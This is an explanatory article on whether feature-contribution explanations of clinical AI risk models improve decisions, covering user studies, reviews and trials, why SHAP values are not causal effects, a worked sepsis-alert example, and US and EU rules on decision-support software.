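Explanations don't always improve users' opinions of a tool. Before using the decision-support tool CORONET, 20 of 23 participants wanted to know which features contributed to its advice. Yet Wysocki and colleagues found no significant change in trust, satisfaction or understanding once participants had this information. About a quarter found the tool more helpful for making safe decisions with the explanation, and the same number found it less helpful. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change.

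Participants who agreed with CORONET decided faster when they had the explanation, in a median of 38 seconds instead of 48. Wysocki and colleagues interpret this as a sign of over-reliance and confirmation bias, but practice could also explain it, because the explained cases always came second.

The sonographers became slightly more confident in their own estimates when they saw explanations, but not significantly more accurate. Their trust in the model did not increase, and most of the small changes in trust were decreases. Confidence, trust and accuracy can therefore change separately, so measuring one doesn't show how the others changed.

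### What the reviews find

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirty-three (73%) measured performance, usually as the share of correct decisions. Only five measured performance, attitudes and actions together, which makes it hard to tell why a tool helped or failed.

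Thirteen of the studies tested how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations were more likely to harm performance when the advice was wrong. One of those three appears to be the antidepressant experiment, in which performance did not differ significantly between explained and unexplained wrong advice. Two other studies found that explanations lowered clinicians' trust in wrong advice.

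These counts can mislead because a study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. In the *JAMA* trial, the estimate of how much explanations helped against the biased model had a margin of error of about 5 points. With 25 clinicians, the same design would have had a margin of about 21 points, far more than any plausible benefit. Designs in which each person tries every version are more precise, but small samples remain a problem.

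Most of these studies are small. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that the typical sample in 31 evaluations was below 25 clinicians. In the last stage of screening, Jackson and colleagues excluded 222 studies for having too few participants, about five times as many as they kept.

Gambetti and colleagues conclude that explanations generally increase trust and confidence in diagnoses, but often increase mental effort too. Changes in behaviour are less common. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies of clinicians working with AI, found that 28 reported more trust, confidence or willingness to use a system, but only 11 reported a positive change in what clinicians did.

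Many developers never test their explanations on clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method, most often SHAP. Few connected the explanations to treatment decisions, clinicians' behaviour or use on a ward.

### Trials with real patients

Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. They also cite two evaluations of deployed systems, published in 2023 and 2025, one on preventing blood clots in hospitalised children and the other on triage in emergency departments. They report that clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their own judgement, and that patient outcomes did not change.

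*Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia* reports the largest test, a randomised trial with about 69,000 surgical patients. In half of the operating rooms, a remote team advised the anaesthesia staff, using machine-learning forecasts, automatic alerts and its own review of each case. Patients with and without this support had similar rates of respiratory failure (3.2% in both groups), kidney injury (7.0% with support and 7.1% without) and delirium (32.6% with support and 32.1% without).

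This trial included a second one. According to the *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement*, clinicians on the remote team predicted complications after surgery with and without machine-learning assistance. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports that the assistance did not improve their predictions. *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, an October 2026 review, attributes this to clinicians sticking to their first estimates.

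None of these trials isolates the effect of explanations on patient outcomes, because they compare some form of assistance with none, as does the trial that SingHealth registered for its surgical risk model. If assistance improves outcomes, the score alone might have done as well, and if it doesn't, the cause could be the score, the explanation or the lack of a useful response to either.

A trial that did isolate explanations would have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a complication rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each group needs about

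*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients. Suppose 3.2% of patients have respiratory failure when staff see only the score, and explanations reduce this to 2.9%. The trial would need about 52,000 patients in each group, or half as many again as the telemedicine trial had in total. Assigning whole operating rooms or hospitals to each version would raise the number further. It is more practical to measure whether staff chose the right treatment or found an error in the record, and to reserve patient outcomes for testing the tool as a whole.

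### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how accurate the model is compared with its users. The sonographers had to judge the stage of pregnancy by eye, which is not how they normally do it, and their average error was two and a half times the model's. When users are that much less accurate than the model, almost anything that makes them rely on it more will improve their estimates, but the same explanation would worsen the estimates of clinicians who are already more accurate than the model.

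Evidence is mixed on how much AI helps clinicians with different levels of experience. Jackson and colleagues found nine studies in which AI assistance helped experts and less experienced clinicians about equally, six in which it helped the less experienced more and two in which it helped experts more. Experts generally trusted AI less, and in two studies they were better at resisting wrong advice. The few results on explanations are also mixed. In one study, explanations helped experts but not other clinicians when the model was uncertain. In another, experts who found the explanations useful performed worse.

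Explanations can affect people very differently. When Nicolson and colleagues added them, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, although with ten participants the study could have detected only a strong relationship. An average across participants hides these opposite reactions.

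Time pressure probably matters too, although researchers have hardly tested how it affects the use of explanations. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues describe, a time limit made clinicians' diagnoses worse when they worked alone but not when they had AI, because they relied on it more. A busy doctor on a ward may also rely on the AI more and skip the explanation. The CORONET participants had no time limit, yet half of them finished the questionnaire, which covered ten patients, in 16 minutes or less.

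The task also determines whether an explanation gives people anything to check. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) notes that the benefit of explanations depends largely on whether they let users verify the answer. A radiologist can examine a shadow that a heat map highlights on an X-ray. Feature contributions seldom let a clinician verify a predicted risk in this way. A surgeon who sees a haemoglobin of 9 and an age of 78 can't tell from those facts whether a predicted 8% risk of death is right.

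The surgeon can, however, check whether the haemoglobin and age are correct. The experiments with deliberately faulty advice did not test this, because the fault was always in the model or its recommendation rather than in the patient's record.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether explanations help clinicians catch errors in patient records. Researchers could put one wrong value into some of the cases, show one group of clinicians the score alone and another the score with each feature's contribution, and count how many in each group find the error. A third group should see the score with a plain list of the patient's values, because the list might work just as well without the contributions.

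## What an explanation can justify in a treatment decision

Correcting a wrong input value is one of the safest uses of an explanation, because staff can check the value against its source. Changing a treatment requires much stronger evidence, because a feature's contribution describes how the model's prediction depends on that feature, while a treatment effect is the change in a patient's outcome when someone intervenes. The two can differ in size and even in sign.

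### Drugs that went with lower predicted mortality

In the schizophrenia study, antidepressants lowered the predicted risk of death in every analysis, and diuretics lowered it for some patients with cardiovascular disease. Banerjee and colleagues had not expected the result for antidepressants, and they couldn't look for a mechanism because the structured records did not include how patients died. They also explain that such patterns can arise without any benefit from a drug, because doctors may prefer one drug for patients who tend to do well and keep another for the severely ill because they believe it is effective.

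An invented clinic with 1,000 patients shows the problem. Antidepressants have no effect on survival there, but doctors prescribe them more often to patients who come to their appointments:

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular contact, antidepressant | 300 | 9 | 3% |
| Regular contact, no antidepressant | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Little contact, antidepressant | 100 | 9 | 9% |
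| Little contact, no antidepressant | 400 | 36 | 9% |

A model that doesn't know about contact sees 18 deaths among 400 patients on antidepressants (4.5%) and 42 among the other 600 (7%). Its contrast for antidepressants is therefore −2.5 percentage points:

P(death | drug) − P(death | no drug) = 4.5% − 7% = −2.5 points

The treatment effect compares what would happen if everyone took the drug with what would happen if nobody did. Statisticians write this with "do", which means that someone sets the treatment regardless of the usual reasons for prescribing it:

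P(death | do(drug)) − P(death | do(no drug)) = 6% − 6% = 0

Both figures are 6% because half of the patients have a 3% risk and half have a 9% risk, with or without the drug. The contrast correctly describes the model, but prescribing antidepressants to everyone would not save anyone.

Banerjee and colleagues say they are not claiming causation, that nobody should change clinical practice because of their data, and that randomised trials should test their hypotheses. But they also suggest that the lower mortality associated with antidepressants and second-generation antipsychotics may matter to clinicians who hesitate to prescribe these drugs because of side effects. A reader could easily take that as encouragement to prescribe, even though the association for antipsychotics changed sign in another split of the data.

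### When an accurate model gives bad advice

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, built a simulation in which they knew every cause. They trained a boosted-tree model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients to predict kidney disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions, then calculated SHAP values:

| Feature | True role in the simulation | Role in the model | Wrong conclusion a reader might draw |
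|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | None; diabetes leads to both insulin and kidney disease | Strongest feature, raises predicted risk | Stopping insulin protects the kidneys |
| Smoking | Causes kidney disease by raising blood pressure | Weakest feature | Smoking hardly matters |
| Age | Raises the risk | Lowers the predicted risk | Older patients need less checking |

Insulin looked dangerous because the model had no feature for diabetes. Smoking looked unimportant because the model also had blood pressure, which carried most of the same information. The sign of age's effect reversed because the data covered only hospital patients, and older people are often in hospital for other reasons.

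On 100,000 new simulated patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.80 and was well calibrated. Because the three mistakes lie in the reader's interpretation, testing the model's predictions would not have exposed any of them. Carriero and colleagues conclude that a surprising sign does not necessarily mean the model is faulty, and that an explanation is a poor basis for advising patients.

A transparent model has the same limitation. Anyone can read the weights of a logistic regression, but the weight for insulin would still reflect the missing diabetes diagnosis. Carriero and colleagues point out that the assumptions needed to interpret a weight as a causal effect usually hold for at most one feature in a model, typically a treatment the researchers set out to study.

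### The promise about cholesterol

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, showed ten cardiologists and internists several kinds of explanation for three patients. On average, the clinicians rated statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%" 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.5 for a SHAP chart of the whole population and 3.1 for LIME. They liked being able to act on these statements, and one said, "I can tell the patient what to change".

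The paper gives no causal evidence for the 15%. Its main data set contains 303 patients from Cleveland, and the label records whether each of them already had heart disease. A lower cholesterol value may reduce the model's predicted probability that a patient has the disease, but treatment next month can't change whether the patient has it today. It is also unclear whether 15% is a relative reduction or a drop of 15 percentage points, and how the cholesterol would fall. A statin and a wasting illness can both lower cholesterol, with very different consequences for the patient.

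Cholesterol is a misleadingly easy example because lowering it does help. Randomised trials of statins have found that lowering LDL cholesterol by about 40 mg/dL cuts heart attacks and strokes by roughly a fifth. A doctor who repeated the statement from the display might give reasonable advice, but only because those trials support it. The same software could produce an equally definite statement about stopping insulin without such evidence.

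### What a causal claim needs

To tell a patient that a change will lower the risk, a doctor needs evidence on these points:

- **A defined action.** "Start this statin at this dose now" is something a study can test. "Have lower cholesterol" is not, because there are many ways to get there.
- **Comparable patients.** A randomised trial makes the treated and untreated groups similar on average. An observational study has to measure and adjust for everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, such as contact with the clinic in the invented example.
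- **The right timing.** The study must start counting when the decision is made and must not adjust for consequences of the treatment. Adjusting for blood pressure would hide most of the harm from smoking in the simulation.
- **Patients like this one on both treatments.** If every patient with severe disease got the drug, the data can't show what happens without it.

SHAP doesn't provide any of this. Some newer methods aim to give causal explanations, but Carriero and colleagues note that they require a diagram of how all the relevant features affect each other and the outcome, which researchers rarely have for a clinical model. A more practical option is a model that predicts a patient's risk under each of two treatments. It still needs the evidence in the list, but only for one decision rather than for every feature.

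A risk score can also contribute to a treatment decision without any explanation. If a trial has measured the relative risk with treatment, then

absolute benefit = risk without treatment × (1 − relative risk).

If a statin trial finds a relative risk of 0.8, treatment would lower risk by 2 percentage points for a patient whose risk score predicts a 10% untreated risk, and by 0.4 points for one whose predicted risk is 2%. This calculation assumes that the relative effect is similar for both patients and that the score predicts risk without treatment. If many patients in the training data started statins during follow-up, the score will underestimate untreated risk.

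### Five uses and the evidence for each

The more harm a mistake could do, the more evidence a use requires:

| Use | What the explanation offers | Evidence needed besides the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a data entry | The values the model received, and which ones matter most | The original result, chart or patient |
| Deciding what to examine | A list of leads | Medical judgement that the examination is worth its cost and risk |
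| Informing the patient | The main facts behind the score | Good calibration in similar patients, and wording that doesn't imply causes |
| Overriding the score | A clue that an input is wrong or a fact is missing | Confirmation of the error, or a finding that the model lacks |
| Changing treatment | At most, an idea to investigate | A trial, a sound causal study or an accepted guideline |

An implausible contribution from a feature is a weak reason to override a score, since the model that reversed the sign for age in the simulation was well calibrated. A relevant fact that the model never received is a much better reason, such as the recent chemotherapy that the CORONET tool did not take into account. Hospitals should record overrides and what happened to the patients afterwards, because without those records nobody can tell whether the staff's corrections are more accurate than the score.

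### A patient with diabetes and a high sepsis score

Suppose a man of 64 with type 2 diabetes is on a general ward, and a model puts his risk of sepsis in the next 12 hours at 16%. The average for the ward is 4%. This invented display shows why:

| Feature | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 26 per minute | +5 points |
| Lactate | 3.6 mmol/L | +4 points |
| Glucose | 19 mmol/L | +3 points |
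| Diabetes | Yes | −1 point |
| All other features | | +1 point |

1. **See the patient.** The nurse goes to the bedside before studying the chart. If he is confused, cold or has low blood pressure, the team starts emergency treatment. The explanation can't settle whether he is in danger, and reading it must not delay anyone who can.

2. **Check the values.** The display has told the nurse which entries matter most to the score. She counts his breathing again and finds out when the lab took the lactate sample. If the true breathing rate is 16, someone should correct it and rerun the model instead of subtracting 5 points from the score. The explanation can't show whether a value is correct.

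3. **Look for a cause.** Fast breathing and high lactate justify a search for infection, including his feet, where people with diabetes may not feel a wound. But fast breathing, high glucose and raised lactate also fit diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. A ketone test can help to tell them apart, and he may have both, since infection often triggers ketoacidosis. The list of contributions is the same in either case.

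4. **Leave the minus sign alone.** The −1 for diabetes may only be a correction for his high glucose. It gives no reason to think that diabetes protects him or to wait longer before acting.

5. **Choose the treatment.** The team decides on antibiotics from the examination, the tests, local guidelines and the danger of waiting. The +3 for glucose doesn't mean that insulin would lower his risk of sepsis by 3 points. He may well need insulin, but the reason is his glucose and any ketoacidosis.

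6. **Decide whether to stand down.** If he looks well, his breathing is normal on a second count and a new lactate is falling, the doctor can reasonably disagree with the original alert. These findings justify the decision. The explanation only helped the team to look for them, and a time for the next check is still sensible.

7. **Tell him what happened.** A nurse could say, "The computer flagged your breathing and a blood test, so we are checking you for an infection." This is accurate. "Your high sugar is giving you sepsis" would turn a contribution into a cause.

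### Validation or reasons

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods can't show that a decision about one patient is right. They want hospitals to rely instead on thorough validation in varied groups of patients, and they see explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors. Medicine already accepts this kind of evidence for drugs. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieves pain.

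The experiments on decisions mostly support the critics of explanations. Explanations added little when the advice was correct, and in the *JAMA* trial they did not clearly protect clinicians from a biased model. Carriero and colleagues strengthen one part of the critics' argument by showing that even a good description of an accurate model can suggest harmful advice. But they are less dismissive of explanations, and list auditing, exploring data and generating hypotheses as good reasons to use them. They suggest that whether a tool needs explanations depends on the context.

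Validation checks predictions across groups of patients, so a good overall result can hide errors in a subgroup. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 1,000 patients, and 100 of them have the outcome. The model looks perfectly calibrated. But if 100 of the patients have diabetes and 20 of those have the outcome, the true risk for patients with diabetes is 20%, twice the prediction. Validating the model separately in people with diabetes would find this error, while an explanation of one patient's score probably wouldn't.

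Validation, however, will not reveal that someone typed 26 instead of 16 for the man with the high sepsis score. Staff need to see the inputs to catch that error. Validation will also miss a pattern like the one for asthma and pneumonia if the test patients received the same special care, so developers need to inspect the model to find it.

The opposing argument is that clinicians can't answer for a decision, discuss it with a patient or respond to a challenge if they have no reasons for it. The Dutch clinician made this point when asking how a doctor could feel comfortable taking responsibility for a device's thought. The argument is strong against acting on a score alone but weaker as a case for feature contributions, because the clinician has to justify the decision, and the model's arithmetic is only part of that. For example, "His score was high, I examined him, his lactate was rising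 and he had an infected foot" is a good explanation for giving antibiotics, with or without SHAP values.

Ploug and Holm argue in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020) that to contest a diagnosis, a patient needs information about the system's use of data, its possible biases, its performance, and how the work is divided between the software and the staff. Most of this concerns the system and the people using it. For the patient's own data, a list of inputs and the chance to have the model rerun after a correction would often be more useful than a list of feature contributions.

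Feature contributions can also make doctors think they have a good reason for a decision when they don't. A doctor could sincerely cite a tidy display of contributions to defend a bad decision. Validation should justify using the score at all, and the inputs and examination should justify acting on it for a particular patient. Contributions can help staff decide which inputs to check first.

### US rules on medical software

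Neither the US rules nor the EU AI Act explicitly requires software to show how much each feature contributed to a prediction, though the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support the professional's judgement rather than replace it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

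The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on these criteria. For the fourth criterion, it recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output alert the user to missing, corrupted or unexpected values. The agency adds that seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient helps clinicians. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the fourth criterion in other ways.

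One example in the guidance comes close to requiring feature contributions. A program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, gives too little detail about its development and validation data, and doesn't let the clinician understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A list of SHAP values might help with the third problem but wouldn't address the other two. A readable rule or a plain statement of the main factors might also help with the third.

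A good explanation can't exempt an urgent alert from regulation as a medical device. The FDA treats software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device because the alarm supports a time-critical decision and the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alarm. The agency also warns that people rely too heavily on automated suggestions when they have to act fast. The software monitoring the man on the ward would therefore probably be regulated as a device, however clear its display.

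The FDA can regulate software less strictly when its predictions are less urgent. Under the guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, provided that it meets the other criteria. The FDA still oversees a program that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate action. In the transcript of a March 2026 FDA meeting, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that the less strict policy can cover a tool that gives a single risk score. The official also said that use in acute care doesn't by itself make a tool a device, and that some predictions of harm within 24 hours may still meet the fourth criterion.

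### US certification of health records

Electronic health record software must meet a separate set of rules to be federally certified. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to offer its users 31 "source attributes", as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes. These include who built and funded the tool, its intended use, known risks, training data and performance. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users could reach this information on the screen or through a link.

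These attributes, often called a model card, describe the tool as a whole and are the same whatever a patient's sepsis score, so the rule never required anyone to break down an individual score. It did give clinicians some of the information the Dutch interviewees wanted, such as which patients the training data covered.

The requirement is about to end. ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, proposed a version of its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* rule that would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and all the model card requirements. The final rule removes only 14 criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*) but still eliminates the model card requirements (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

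The official text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was published on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 27 December, with some amendments following on 1 January 2027. The old requirement is therefore still formally in force in early December 2026. Once it ends, a hospital that wants the same information will have to ask for it when buying the software.

### The EU AI Act

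The most relevant provisions of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, are Articles 13 and 14. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The phrase "where applicable" leaves room for systems that offer no feature contributions. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay alert to over-reliance and decide not to use the system.

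Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only to systems on a particular list in the Act, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients. Many clinical risk models count as high-risk because they are medical devices, and Article 86 does not cover these unless they are also on the list. A sepsis score on a general ward may therefore fall under Article 13 but not Article 86.

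Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 and the duties for listed systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, and the duties for high-risk systems in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to no later than December 2027 for listed systems and August 2028 for those in devices. A hospital should check the amended text before relying on the original dates. Where Article 86 applies, a contribution chart alone wouldn't satisfy it, because the patient is entitled to know how the hospital used the score in its decision.
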